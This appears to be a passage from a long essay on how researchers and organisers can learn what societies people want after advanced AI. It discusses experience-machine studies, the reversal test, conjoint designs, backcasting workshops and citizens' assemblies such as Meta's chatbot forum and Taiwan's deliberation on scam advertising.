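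The 30-point estimate is rough. De Brigard tested only 24 students for each version, so the 90% margin of error is about 18 points either way, and Weijers tested different students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the effect look larger by reporting that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, but that figure comes from the prison version, which gave people a strong reason to stay in the machine.

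Weijers's estimate is smaller. Support for the machine rose by about 40 points between Nozick's version and the Boris case. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and only the last 12 to Boris having already spent half his life in each place. Choosing for a stranger probably also weakens attachment to one's own life, so attachment to the familiar might explain 12 to 24 points. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that it accounts for between a seventh and about a third of the usual refusal.

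Some of this attachment is reasonable rather than biased, because people who leave a machine they have always lived in would lose everyone they know. When Weijers's participants learned that their families and friends would be in machines anyway, acceptance rose by 26 points, so many of those who refused seem to have cared more about being with these people than about living in reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, now lists risk aversion alongside status quo bias, and caution about an untested device or society can be sensible.

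Other people refuse because they don't accept the terms of the question. In Weijers's test of Nozick's machine, 34% of those who stayed out gave reasons that the scenario had already excluded, such as the chance of a breakdown. *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the laypeople who did, failed to imagine the scenario as described or reacted to things it never mentioned. The poll respondents who reject a world without work because they don't believe the benefits would reach them are doing something similar.

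But the experience machine doesn't show that hedonism is true either. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants could not give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that he asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A harder problem is that choosing reality in this version doesn't require giving up any happiness, so people might choose it even if they only faintly suspect that it matters. The most likely interpretation is that most people value reality to some extent, and about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life if they had no existing life to lose.

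The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world, so the 53% who accepted it show that many people mind being cut off from reality more than they mind artificial happiness. A world without work would be more like the pill, since everyone would still live in reality among other people. But individuals could not decline it, as they could the pill or the machine. *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020) makes a similar distinction between one person's choice to plug in and building a world that shapes the possible lives of others.

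### The reversal test, applied to work

Bostrom and Ord designed their test for people who think making humans more intelligent would have bad consequences even if it were safe, but the test works for anything that can increase or decrease.

1. Take a proposed change that someone thinks would make things worse overall, and identify the quantity it would alter.
2. Ask whether changing that quantity in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
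3. If the person says yes, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on both sides of it.
4. If the person has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

The test is based on the idea that a quantity has many possible values and only a few are better than the values just above and below them, so the present value is unlikely to be one of those few. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep things as they are, but it does not prove that they are biased.

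Suppose most people work about 40 hours a week, and someone opposes a world in which they work none. Asked whether 60 hours would be better, almost everyone will say no. If she agrees, she has to explain why 40 is right, which would be surprising, since nineteenth-century factory workers often worked 60 hours or more and few people want to return to that. She may well concede that 30 would be better, but she can stop at 15 on the grounds that people need some work that others depend on. Bostrom and Ord note that their reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain the best point. The test is therefore evidence against the view that 40 hours is ideal, but it provides little evidence about whether zero is better than 40.

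Bostrom and Ord point out that the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about much longer lives but said it would not want to shorten present ones. The council therefore needed to give a reason to think that the present life span is about right. This argument challenges someone who would refuse to live to 100 in good health much more than someone who would accept 150 but refuse 500.

The obvious reason to prefer the present is that change is disruptive. The United States would probably be better off with metric units, but the disruption of switching might outweigh the gains. Ending paid work would waste skills that people spent decades acquiring, and most countries would have to rebuild their tax and pension systems. Bostrom and Ord answer that a transition happens once while its benefits last. This argument works better for a society than for its members. If the upheaval does as much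 harm as 30 years of the new society would do good, a country that lasts for centuries will gain overall, but a woman of 60 who lives to 85 will lose. She could oppose the change without being biased, though compensation might change her mind.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs. Applied to work, it might go like this. A crop disease forces everyone to work 60 hours a week to keep the same living standard, until engineers build robots that bring the week back to 40. Years later the disease dies out, and the week will fall to 20 if nobody interferes. Should people destroy the robots, or spread the disease again, to stay at 40? Anyone who says no has accepted a move from 40 hours to 20, including the disruption, and so has some reason to want the robots even without the disease. Repeating the test with a second disease and more robots would take the week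 from 20 hours to none.

Bostrom and Ord tell a story about intelligence that involves a poison in the water supply, and they think it would be absurd to put the poison back once it was gone. If the story were about work, some people might choose the equivalent of putting the poison back, since respondents in the Blue Rose poll preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income. Anyone who still made that choice after thinking the story through would probably have reasons beyond attachment to the present.

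The test also does not address a defence that the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that people can have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even if something slightly better could replace it, much as they would not swap a friend for a slightly nicer one. The farmer could defend his way of life on these grounds without claiming that it is the best one possible.

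### What information and discussion could change

Discussion seems most useful for correcting misunderstandings of the question. If someone refuses because she fears the machine will break down, a poll records only her refusal, but in a group, another participant can point out that the machine in the question cannot break down. If she still doesn't believe it, her doubt is on record, and the group can discuss what guarantee would satisfy her. An organiser can also show participants that they ranked the same options differently when choosing between them and when pricing them, and ask which answer they stand by. Participants still construct the preference they end up with, but from reasons they have had a chance to examine.

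Errors in predicting feelings should shrink too. In *Focalism* (2000), Wilson and colleagues asked college football fans how they would feel in the days after a game. Fans who had first written down what else they would be doing on such a day predicted milder and shorter-lived reactions. A group could likewise write down what they would do on an ordinary Tuesday without a job, and ask retired and unemployed people about their Tuesdays. Meeting people who have had more choices can also expose an adaptive preference, as the programme in Andhra Pradesh seems to have done. But participants who all grew up needing wages may overlook the same adaptive preferences.

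Knowing about a bias helps much less. Weijers notes that even social psychologists who know about self-serving bias rate themselves as more moral than average, and the philosophers in Löhr's study were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across versions of the machine. Organisers would probably do better to ask participants the reversed question than to lecture them on status quo bias. They could ask what people who had grown up without jobs would say if somebody offered to introduce jobs.

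More discussion would not remove hypothetical bias, because participants who design a society over a weekend do not have to live in it. The bias would weaken if their decision were binding, which is possible for a town budget but hardly possible for the world after the singularity. Discussion also cannot tell people what they will value in thirty years, though they can allow for this uncertainty by choosing rules that later generations may revise.

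Paul's problem is the hardest to reduce, because people can gain the missing knowledge only through experience. Trials of a basic income or a shorter working week give them some of that experience. But participants know the trial will end, so they keep up their skills and contacts in case they need a job again, and their children still go to school expecting to earn a living.

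## Describing future societies to participants

People can try a shorter working week in a trial, but organisers have to describe futures that cannot be trialled, such as a society in which software can vote. They can give participants a finished scenario to judge, or use conjoint design, which presents many short descriptions whose features vary at random. They can also ask participants to write their own visions, or to try backcasting, in which people picture a future they want and work backwards to what would have to happen first.

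| Method | What organisers put in | What they get out | How it can steer the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished scenarios | A few complete sketches of a society | Ratings, and people's reasons for them | The writer decides which futures appear and how pleasant each one sounds |
| Conjoint design | A list of features, each with two or more settings | The average effect of each feature on support | Nobody can respond to a feature that is missing from the list |
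| Participants' own visions | A prompt and a briefing | Stories, drawings and models | The prompt sets the subject, and whoever sorts the results decides what they mean |
| Backcasting | A target year and a prompt | A wanted future, with steps towards it or obstacles to it | People may drop a future because they can't think of a path to it |

### Why descriptions of utopia put readers off

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports trying to find a utopia that most people would like. He collected visions from existing writing, mostly old fiction, and added some of his own. He then asked several hundred people, recruited online, to rate the most appealing ones on a five-point scale. No utopia averaged as high as 4. Single properties scored much higher, with "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all at 4.5 or more.

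One reason for the gap is that a property describes only one part of life. Someone who reads that no one goes hungry can imagine keeping her street, her friends and her Sunday routine. A full description has to include how people live, and each detail gives somebody a reason to object. If a description has five features, each acceptable to 80% of readers, and the objections are unrelated, only about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power) can accept all five.

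Karnofsky thinks utopias sound dull because trouble is a large part of what people enjoy and remember. Friends bond by getting through difficulties together, and much humour is at somebody's expense. He thinks utopias sound homogeneous because a concrete description has to show a particular way of living, which appeals only to a minority, and readers imagine everyone being made to follow it. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not list, so a described world always seems to lack something.

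Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Members work about four hours a day, choose where to work, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Individually, these sound to Karnofsky like improvements for most people, but when he pictures the whole community he sees fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. When he learns that it also raises children communally and treats personal thanks as taboo, it starts to remind him of Aldous Huxley's dystopia *Brave New World*. He suspects that the problem is mostly with describing a society, since people who lived a thousand years ago might well have found a description of today's world horrible.

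That is probably right about the tennis but less convincing about the taboo on thanks, because a reader who feels uneasy about the taboo may have noticed that social pressure holds the community together. Organisers who blame all such reactions on bad writing would dismiss some of the most useful answers they get.

The highest-rated of Karnofsky's utopias was about freedom. People could do anything that didn't interfere with others, including buying and selling whatever they liked and choosing their children's education. This result surprised Karnofsky, since his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. His utopia built around government scored very poorly. But the winning description also said that everyone could afford whatever they wanted and felt happy, wealthy and fulfilled, so respondents may have been rating those benefits rather than the freedom. A shorter version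 that left out the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, so freedom seems to have contributed to the rating. Even that version may have implied wealth, though, since people who can do whatever they want are presumably not poor.

Writing about freedom in general terms keeps a utopia from feeling homogeneous, but readers then find it hard to picture anything. Karnofsky responds by describing a range of utopias, from a cautious one, which is today's world without cancer, to a radical one, where everyone feels constant pleasure. In one between these, nobody needs to work for food or medical care, and people compete to make elaborate art. One "song" takes the listener through fifty years of an invented person's life, including a marriage and a divorce, before any music plays. A slightly more radical version has the same art but much less jealousy and disappointment.

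Karnofsky also describes a waiting room with a door to each of these worlds. People pick a door and decide how they will reconsider their choice, for instance by returning automatically to the waiting room after ten years. Anyone may also design another world. He finds this arrangement more satisfying than any of the four worlds.

Asking a citizens' group how far along the range they would go, and why they would stop there, could be more useful than asking for a rating. The range would also bias their answers, because people who are offered a range often settle near the middle. The world of elaborate art looks moderate next to endless pleasure, even though it has done away with a large part of today's economy.

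### Finished scenarios

Scenarios are the simplest material for a discussion because everyone has read the same thing. The 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum in the United States gave groups of ordinary citizens written scenarios about human enhancement. Few participants probably arrived with views on brain implants, and the scenarios gave them something definite to argue about.

A small addition to the description of a future society can change participants' answers. A reader commenting on *My hobby running deranged surveys* describes two studies of a hypothetical treatment to halt ageing, in which more people said yes when the description guaranteed good physical and mental health. The guarantee may have changed what people were agreeing to, or only reminded them of the benefits. The reader suggests asking people to write about the consequences before they answer, so that they supply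 the missing details themselves.

Participants also need an alternative to compare each scenario with. Someone who reads about a world without work may be comparing it with her present job, or with losing that job next year. *Particip-AI* (2024) had 295 people in the United States think up uses for AI, then rate the harms and benefits of developing and of not developing each use before choosing between the two. Weighing both options would also help people judge whole societies, but the alternative is harder to describe. If one country rejects a world run by machines while its rivals build one, life in that country will still change, so an honest description of rejection would have to include what the rest of the world does.

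### Varying the features at random

In a conjoint design, organisers list features of a society, give each feature two or more settings, and combine the settings at random. Five features produce 32 possible societies with two settings each, and 243 with three. Each participant judges only one or a few. To find the effect of a feature, researchers subtract the average support for descriptions with one setting from the average support for descriptions with another. The other features are set at random, so their effects roughly even out.

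Conjoint designs are better at showing which features matter than at finding the best-liked society. If 2,000 people each judge one description of a society with five two-setting features, about 1,000 see each setting of every feature. The difference between a feature's two settings then has a 90% margin of error of at most about 3.7 points, and the same people provide this estimate for all five features. But only about 62 people judge each of the 32 complete societies, which leaves a margin of about 10 points.

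They also allow comparisons between unlike things. Immordino and colleagues weighed the enhancement label against side effects, and a study of future societies could similarly weigh a duty to work against company ownership.

An average effect is easy to misreport, however, because it can be positive for a change that most people would reject. Suppose five people compare societies that differ in whether there is a short duty to work and whether citizens or companies own the machines. All five prefer citizen ownership. Two of them care most about having no duty. The other three care most about ownership, but would slightly prefer the duty if the owners were the same. The two features make four societies, or six pairs, and each person chooses one society from every pair. Societies without the duty are chosen in 16 of their 30 appearances, and those with it in 14 of 30. On average, abolishing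 the duty raises a society's chance of being chosen by about 7 percentage points, although three of the five people would keep the duty if nothing else changed.

The two who care most have decided the result. That may be fair, since strong feelings arguably should count for more, but it would be false to report that "most people want to abolish the duty". Random combinations can also be absurd, such as a society that bans digital minds and gives them the vote. Organisers can exclude these, but they then have to allow for the exclusions when they compare averages. The method also doesn't collect reasons, so if it showed that the nurse from the earlier example turns down societies where companies own the machines, somebody would still have to ask her why.

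### Visions that participants write

Asking people to write their own visions should reveal features that no organiser thought of listing. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops for members of the public, with eight and six participants, including students, priests, journalists and retired people. Participants completed stories that began with someone waking up to find that something extraordinary, or something awful, had happened with an AI agent. They also built models of agents out of Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper, and told the others how the agents might affect the communities they were for.

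The workshops produced 14 models. In a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, research and charities placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and judged whether they would work. Schneiders and colleagues found it hard to turn the models into anything a developer could use. They also concede that their opening talk on AI may have influenced participants, since computer scientists chose its content.

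A further weakness is that each workshop had new participants, so the people who made the models weren't there to explain them to the experts. That matters more when the subject is a whole society. For example, a woman might draw neighbours baking bread together because she wants her neighbours to need her. Without her explanation, an expert might just point out that machines will bake the bread better.

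Two European projects, CIVISTI and CIMULACT, focused on translating citizens' visions of the future they wanted into recommendations for what research Europe should fund. Citizens wrote the visions, and experts worked out the recommendations. In CIVISTI, citizens also judged the recommendations, so they could object if one had missed the point of a vision. Organisers of an exercise on post-singularity societies could copy that step. But a research agenda can't easily include a wish for a new law, or for scientists to leave something alone.

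Competitions produce much more detailed worlds than a workshop can, but their rules limit what people may imagine. The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest required every world to contain strong AI, so a team could not enter a world where humanity had decided against building it, even if they thought that future was best.

### Reasoning back from a wanted future

Organisers in Taiwan found that asking people how they felt about AI governance produced vague answers, because the subject covers almost everything. So they used backcasting, asking participants to describe their ideal outcome in 2040, in a society that lives alongside AI, and then to name the immediate concerns that stood in its way. Most people named online fraud, deepfakes, fake persons and the manipulation of the public, which a 447-person assembly later took up.

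The exercise set priorities for the present, as its organisers wanted. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the ideal futures contributed, since people asked only about their worries might also have named fraud. What participants wrote about 2040 is more useful for learning what society they want. The nurse and the farmer could both want an end to deepfakes but hope for very different lives afterwards, and the organisers would need to keep such differences, which a shared list of obstacles hides.

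In Hungary, researchers held two one-day workshops in the summer of 2022 for people who worked with AI or other technology. All the participants were white, and all but one were men. They sketched ideal futures, which the researchers combined into one text for them to revise. The participants then set goals for 2060 and worked back through steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025, a method called backcasting. They described a society that lives in harmony with both AI and nature. They assumed that humans would go on directing AI's development even once AI could fully develop itself. Many AI researchers would call that the hardest part of the problem, but backcasting doesn't require participants to judge how likely their preferred future is.

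The largest of these exercises is the Global AI Dialogues. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, report that it brought together 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. Organisers selected them from people who had registered, aiming for a mix of ages, genders and knowledge of AI. Half a day or a day of discussion covered either generative AI, which produces text and images, or software that processes faces. A session went roughly like this:

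1. Participants read material that experts had checked, heard short talks and tried the tools themselves.
2. Groups of mostly four to seven people picked one of three topics and a "what if" question, such as what would happen if the police adopted software that processes faces.
3. They mapped direct and indirect consequences, with the help of cards listing risks from academic research.
4. They voted on the most important consequences and judged how likely and how serious these were.
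5. They worked out who could bring about the outcome they wanted.
6. They described a desirable future and reasoned back to the measures it would require.

Afterwards, 96% to 100% of those who had discussed generative AI said it could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. For face processing, the range was 75% to 100%. More than 90% of each group wanted legally binding rules.

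Participants' near-unanimous yes to generative AI committed them to very little, because it was conditional on requirements they had just spent hours writing. The "what if" questions also began with the technology already in place, although groups were free to conclude that they didn't want it. The lower figures for face processing suggest that people used that freedom and were not approving whatever the organisers presented.

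*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the sessions about generative AI in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, which had 30, 23 and 23 participants. The organisers chose the topics of education, public services and the arts partly based on an earlier survey of 1,070 laypeople and 61 policymakers and advisers, which is a sensible way to let outsiders influence the agenda. But groups this small can't represent a country, and the Japanese session lasted three and a half hours while the others lasted six, so differences between countries may partly be due to session length.

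Backcasting can also reveal disagreements among people who share a vision. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, ran a workshop in which leaders from several sectors wrote visions of a good future and then planned actions to reach it. When they turned their shared hopes into actions, they disagreed over whether openness was a goal in itself or a means, and whether it should be compulsory. The participants were specialists discussing software, but citizens who all say they want a free society may well split in the same way when asked what the law should say.

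### Who writes the menu

Whichever method organisers use, someone has to supply the first ideas, and much of the best-known writing about life after AGI comes from the companies building it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei and *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei imagines a world where most diseases have been defeated, people live twice as long and liberal democracy has won for good. His essay is about ten times as long as Altman's and much more hedged.

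Barkett nevertheless finds the same four moves in both. The writers say they are not prophets but prophesy anyway. They present AGI as the next stage of history, acknowledge risks within an optimistic story, and make their own kind of company central to the outcome while saying little about its commercial interests. Barkett also observes that they leave out futures in which AI develops more slowly, or under other institutions, rather than arguing against them.

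Barkett reads the texts closely but doesn't study their readers, and two essays are limited evidence for a claim about an industry. He accepts that imitation and market pressure may partly explain the likeness. Essayists also don't have to describe futures they don't favour. Most Americans in Teslo's survey rejected a world without work and an AI-run future, which is evidence against any claim that company visions persuade the public.

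The charge is stronger against the questions people are asked. Teslo's respondents could reject the futures they were offered, but they had no chance to say what they would prefer.

Companies have kept supplying visions of the future. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a short story about what a positive singularity might look like (Clark, 2026). In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave argues that averting catastrophe is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want (Cave, 2026). With the turmoil of the twentieth century in mind, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, and asks how AGI could help create the conditions for humans to flourish. This is close to MacAskill's idea of a way station. Cave is an academic at Cambridge, but his essay appeared on the website of an institute that belongs to Google DeepMind.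 Even this call for modesty about utopia therefore reached its readers through a company that is building AGI, though that is no reason to think Cave wrong.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 essay, covers a wider range of proposals and sorts them into five overlapping groups. Organisers could turn each group into a question for citizens if they spelled out what it would require a person to accept.

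| Group of visions | Central idea | What a citizen might have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Great wealth, and AI agents that bargain cheaply, make cooperation pay better than conflict | People who start ahead may stay ahead |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave | An authority that protects the right to leave, and that nobody can leave |
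| Waypoint futures | People put off permanent choices and keep their options open | Some benefits come later |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity makes a deal with its AI successors and keeps a limited share of the universe | AI controls the rest |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want and brings it about | A machine's reading of her wishes, perhaps over her own |

The essay treats the groups as ingredients that people can combine, which is a reason to vary individual features instead of asking citizens to choose among five finished societies. It also criticizes most company leaders for describing little beyond curing cancer and solving energy. Those goals don't settle who holds power afterwards, or what happens to things that stay scarce however rich everyone is, such as high status.

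The essay's other main criticism is that positive visions seldom explain how to reach them. This is a serious omission for a citizens' group, because people who distrust the benefits of AI largely doubt the route to them. The essay is itself limited, since it draws mostly on one circle of English-language writers and lists religious thought and non-Western philosophy as sources still to explore. Participants could help fill this gap by writing their own visions.

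### One society in two versions

A sample description can show how these methods might fit together. It uses a fixed text with five gaps, and nobody has tested it on participants.

> It is the year 2080. Machines do nearly all the jobs people once did for pay, and everyone has enough food, housing and medical care. [Work.] [Ownership.] [Who decides.] [Digital minds.] [Right to leave.] People still fall in love, quarrel and get bored. You don't know what your place in this society would be.

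The sentence about quarrels is meant to make the society sound less dull. The last sentence is adapted from Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own position. Digital minds are persons that exist as software.

| Feature | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Nobody has to work, and few people have jobs | Every adult must do ten hours a week of caring, teaching or repairs |
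| Ownership | A few companies own the machines and pay a tax that funds everyone's income | Every citizen owns an equal share of the machines and cannot sell it |
| Who decides | An AI system makes the major public decisions | Elected people make the major decisions, with advice from AI |
| Digital minds | They have the same rights as humans, including the vote | The law forbids anyone to create them |
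| Right to leave | Anyone may join a community with other rules but loses the income | Anyone may join a community with other rules and keeps the income |

The nurse is tired of taking orders, so she would prefer A if she read only the line about work. If she read all five lines, she might well choose B. Her income in A depends on a tax that a few very powerful companies might one day stop paying, and she would lose that income if she left. She could decide that working ten hours a week is worth it to avoid those risks. The farmer would probably choose B as well, because he believes in work. A count of their choices would show two people in favour of B, but not that the nurse dislikes the part the farmer likes best.

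Judging by the Blue Rose polls, B would probably win easily in the United States. A newspaper might then report that people want a duty to work, although they may have chosen B for its other four features and despite the duty. To find out, organisers would need a version C, which is B without the duty. Suppose, using invented figures, that 25% of people accept A, 60% accept B and 70% accept C. The duty would then have lowered support for B by ten percentage points, and most people would have accepted it for the sake of the other features.

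Organisers would have to test the wording separately. "Every adult must do ten hours a week" and "nobody has to do more than ten hours a week" can describe the same rule, but the second sounds more appealing. A poll could give each wording to half the respondents. Unlike a poll, a citizens' group could agree on a sentence that both a nurse and a farmer consider fair before anyone votes.

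## Deliberation in groups chosen by lot

To find out what a whole country might say after deliberating, organisers need participants who resemble the country and a way to tell whether the deliberation changed anyone's mind. The most widely used method is the mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate on an issue. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) cites an OECD database of 733 mini-publics held up to 2023. Mini-publics have addressed subjects such as climate policy, city planning and water charges.

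### From the lottery to the final vote

Organisers usually draw lots twice. They send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then draw again among the people who say yes, with quotas so that the final group matches the population on age, sex, education and region. Suppose 300 people volunteer, 210 of them with degrees, in a country where 35% of adults have degrees. A group of 100 needs 35 graduates and 65 others, so a graduate who volunteers has a one-in-six chance of a place, and a volunteer without a degree has a nearly three-in-four chance.

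Quotas correct only for what organisers measure. The 65 people without degrees all answered a letter about the future of society that most of their neighbours ignored, so they may be more curious or more worried than those neighbours. Organisers can add a quota for attitudes, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 for concern about climate change. An assembly on post-singularity societies could ask volunteers beforehand about a world without work, then select members to match the split of 65% against and 20% in favour that Teslo reported.

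Organisers then prepare a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal, and they typically ask an advisory committee of people with different views to check it. This is harder when the subject is a distant society. In a planning dispute, the developer and the residents can each send someone to object to the draft. Digital minds can't do that, and some proposals, such as a compulsory ten-hour week, have no lobby to argue for them.

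Participants then split into groups of about ten. A facilitator keeps each group to the agenda and draws out quiet members, without offering opinions. The groups write questions and put them to a panel of experts in front of everyone. Participants can use these questions to raise what the briefing left out, such as who would collect a tax from companies that own all the machines.

A deliberative poll ends with a confidential questionnaire, while a citizens' assembly or jury ends with recommendations, which members usually vote on. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* recommends looking for common ground that a supermajority (well above half) can accept. Written recommendations give politicians something to act on, but members who disagree may give way at the end just to get the text finished. A questionnaire avoids that pressure but produces only numbers. For questions about future societies,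 it would make sense to use both, with the questionnaire first.

Someone also has to act on an assembly's conclusions. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) describes regular assemblies in Brussels where 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament work out proposals together. Even in Brussels, elected politicians often remain free to reject the proposals.

### Measuring what the discussion changed

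People can change their minds over a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the discussion. For example, a large AI company might announce halfway through that it will pay a dividend to every citizen. Organisers therefore ask a control group the same questions at the same times, and subtract the change among controls from the change among deliberators.

| Oppose a world without work | Before | After | Change |
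|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberators | 65% | 50% | −15 points |
| Controls | 65% | 60% | −5 points |

The news presumably moved both groups by five points, which leaves ten points as the effect of taking part. This assumes that the deliberators would have changed as much as the controls if they had stayed at home. The assumption is safest when organisers assign people at random and few drop out, and weaker when only the keenest of those invited turn up.

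The ten points also combine the effects of the reading, the experts, the other participants and the flattering experience of being asked. To separate these effects, organisers would need another group that got the briefing but never met. A net figure can also understate how many people changed their answers. If 20 in every 100 deliberators stopped opposing a world without work and five started, opposition fell by 15 points, but 25 people changed their answer. Organisers can count these changes only if they match each person's two questionnaires.

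The size of a shift in opinion doesn't prove that people thought hard, though, because a considered judgement may be the opinion someone started with. People's answers to knowledge questions and the reasons they give for their views are better evidence.

### Why 600 people can count as 140

The usual margin of error assumes that people's answers are independent. That is roughly true before the discussion, if organisers assigned people to groups at random. Afterwards, the twelve people in a group have heard the same stories and perhaps been swayed by one very persuasive member. If that person had joined another group, everyone in this one might have answered differently.

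Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation. If 600 people deliberate in 50 groups of 12 and ρ is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. The 600 then provide about as much information as 140 people who never met (600 / 4.3). For an answer near 50%, the 90% margin of error grows from 3.4 points to about 7. If ρ were 1, the 600 would provide only as much information as 50 people, one for each group.

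Smaller groups reduce the problem. The same 600 people in 100 groups of six would count as 240, if the correlation stayed at 0.3. But six people have fewer kinds of experience among them than twelve, and organisers need twice as many facilitators.

### Chatbots in four countries

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the best-documented deliberative poll on AI over a weekend in October 2023, with Meta, which makes AI chatbots, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated, while 1,108 controls only filled in two surveys. Deliberators considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users, such as whether a chatbot should say that it isn't human and whether people should be allowed to have romances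 with one. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, they met by video in 166 small groups. Software managed the speaking queue, intervened if someone was rude and prompted people who hadn't spoken.

| Country | Deliberators | Had used a chatbot, before and after | Thought AI had a positive impact, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 62.0%, 74.3% | 77.6%, 81.7% |
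| Germany | 402 | 61.7%, 69.0% | 56.4%, 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 64.2%, 73.6% | 65.8%, 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 59.5%, 71.3% | 49.8%, 54.4% |

The following changes are among deliberators, without subtracting changes among the controls. Views of AI became more favourable by four to nine points. Although the forum was organised with Meta, participants also became more aware of AI's faults. Agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In Germany, the share who thought chatbots would make people feel less lonely rose from 31.3% to 38.9%, still a minority. The views of people who had used chatbots and those who hadn't generally moved closer together.

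Some of these shifts are less certain because participants deliberated in groups. Chang and colleagues tested the shifts with t-tests, which ordinarily treat participants as independent. The gains in favourable views in Brazil, Germany and the United States were significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. With about nine people in a group, an intraclass correlation of 0.09 in how people changed would make all three gains statistically insignificant. Spain's gain would remain significant at a correlation of 0.2.

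The bigger doubt is about who took part. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from panels they had joined voluntarily, and 5,476 of them were interested in the forum. It then invited 3,974 to deliberate, and 39% came, while 74% of the people assigned to the control group finished their surveys. Giving up a weekend takes much more commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed even if the groups started out alike.

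Chang and colleagues say that, after weighting by characteristics such as age, gender and education, the results apply to each country's general population. That seems too confident, because nearly 60% of the American deliberators had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas the Pew Research Center found in July 2023 that about 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. The forum probably shows how people who are curious about technology respond to a weekend of discussion.

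In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of AI and Its Associated Factors*, a later analysis of the same data, Fan, Lee and Siu study participants' "imaginaries", a sociologist's term for shared pictures of the future people want or want to avoid. Participants wanted AI to ask for consent and protect privacy, and they wanted to avoid human rights violations and AI replacing contact between people. The concern about human contact bears on post-singularity societies, since it echoes the voters who told Change Research that nursing and teaching need a human being. The other answers probably reflect the forum's agenda, since participants spent two days on chatbots and personal data and were not asked who should own the machines.

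Meta held another forum on generative AI in 2024. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that each of the two forums drew more than 1,000 people, from both Western countries and the Global South. Together they covered near-term questions about a product, such as openness with users, cultural sensitivities and how long companies keep data.

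### Scam advertisements and power cuts

Taiwan's assembly on scam advertising, which followed the backcasting exercise, had more influence on the law. In 2024, fraudsters were using deepfakes of well-known people to sell false investments. Organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, and from those willing to take part they chose 447 people who together resembled the population. The participants met at 44 virtual tables. According to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, the main rule was that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go forward. More than 85% of participants, across party lines, supported the final package. Parliament changed the law within months, and advertisers on social media now have to prove who they are.

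Tang's rule is good for finding proposals that people can share, but it makes the members of a table much less independent of one another. Each idea put forward already has a table's approval, so the number of tables that reached it separately is a better measure of its support than the number of people.

The subject also made agreement easier. Nobody at the tables favoured fraud, so participants could concentrate on which remedy would work without restricting free speech. The nurse and the farmer don't even agree on the problem, so an 85% majority on scams is poor evidence that a group could reach 85% on whether people should have to work.

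Pop Stefanija and Heyman ran a jury of about 20 Brussels residents on a hypothetical AI system that would decide who gets electricity when there isn't enough for everyone. The researchers gave the jurors a speculative story and pictures made with generative AI to help them imagine the system. After learning about the subject and discussing it, the jurors ranked kinds of household by priority, ranked the values behind that order, and wrote conditions for upholding those values.

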